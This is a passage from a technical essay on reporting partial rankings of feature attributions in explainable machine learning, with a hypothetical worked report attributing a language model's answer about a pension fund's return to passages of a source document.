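Many users want one ordered list. The practitioners in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) considered two explanations different if they put the features of interest in different orders. A laboratory that can test only a few dozen genes also has to choose which ones, and a lender has to give a reason for refusing a loan.

The usual reply is that an unresolved order carries no information about the model. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) ranks Dutch hospitals and gives tied ones a shared set of ranks, because a tiny change in performance could put them in any order. *The Attribution Impossibility*, whose DASH method also reports ties, warns that a lender's stated reason for refusing a loan could otherwise change whenever it retrains its model.

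The reply is right for exact ties but too strong for near-ties. Two units 0.02 apart come out in the right order in 76% of runs when s is 0.02, which isn't enough to pass a test but is better than chance. In Neuhof and Benjamini's example with real bicycle-rental data, samples of 50 records put two features in one order 69% of the time and in the other 29%. Someone forced to choose should go with the larger weight, unless the choice has consequences that the weights don't measure.

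A partial ranking still allows that choice, because the user can sort the units by weight, mark the ties and break them by a stated rule, such as preferring official sources. The main benefit is that two reports will rarely contradict each other. When two units are exactly tied, two full rankings order them differently half the time, while two reports that use a 5% test give opposite orders in about one case in 800. The reports can still differ in how many pairs they rank, since a pair near the cut-off passes in some runs and fails in others. A report that ranks no pairs is perfectly stable, so every report should include the number of pairs it has resolved.

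### A worked report

Suppose a language model answers a question about a pension fund's return from a document with 26 passages. Two of them state the return, so the user merges them before masking, which leaves 25 units. The user then runs the surrogate eight times with 100 new half-and-half masks per run and fits least squares to all 800 masks. The residual standard deviation is 0.1, and each weight has a standard error of about 0.007. The results might look like this:

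| Unit | Weight (95% interval) | Runs in which LASSO selected it | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: passages 2 and 9 (same fact) | 0.41 (0.40 to 0.42) | 8 of 8 | 1 |
| B: passage 4 | 0.22 (0.21 to 0.23) | 8 of 8 | 2–3 |
| C: passage 7 | 0.21 (0.20 to 0.22) | 8 of 8 | 2–3 |
| D: passage 1 | 0.12 (0.11 to 0.13) | 8 of 8 | 4 |
| E: passage 11 | 0.06 (0.05 to 0.07) | 6 of 8 | 5 |
| 20 other passages | at most 0.015 in absolute value | 0 to 2 of 8 | 6–25 |

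The ranks are Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges, based on absolute weights. The notes below the table would cover the remaining points:

- **Settings.** Hidden passages were deleted from the prompt. Each run used a different seed, and the selection counts come from separate LASSO fits with λ = 0.01. The user merged passages 2 and 9 before the first run.
- **Ties.** B leads C by 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.03. If the true gap is 0.01, a 90% chance of verifying it would take about 8,400 masks. Sood's test confirms A, B and C as the top three, at least 0.07 ahead of the rest.
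- **Stability.** The average Kendall's τ between single runs is 0.89 for units A to E. This leaves out the 20 near-zero passages. B ranked above C in five runs and below it in three, and no other pair among the five changed order. Counting B and C as tied leaves nine pairs, on which all the runs agree.
- **Faithfulness.** R² is 0.87 on 400 fresh masks, compared with −0.62 after shuffling the weights among the units. Deleting the top three units lowers the output by 0.84, compared with an average of 0.12 for three random units. Swapping B and C would lower R² by less than 0.001 and leave the deletion score unchanged, so neither score can settle their order.
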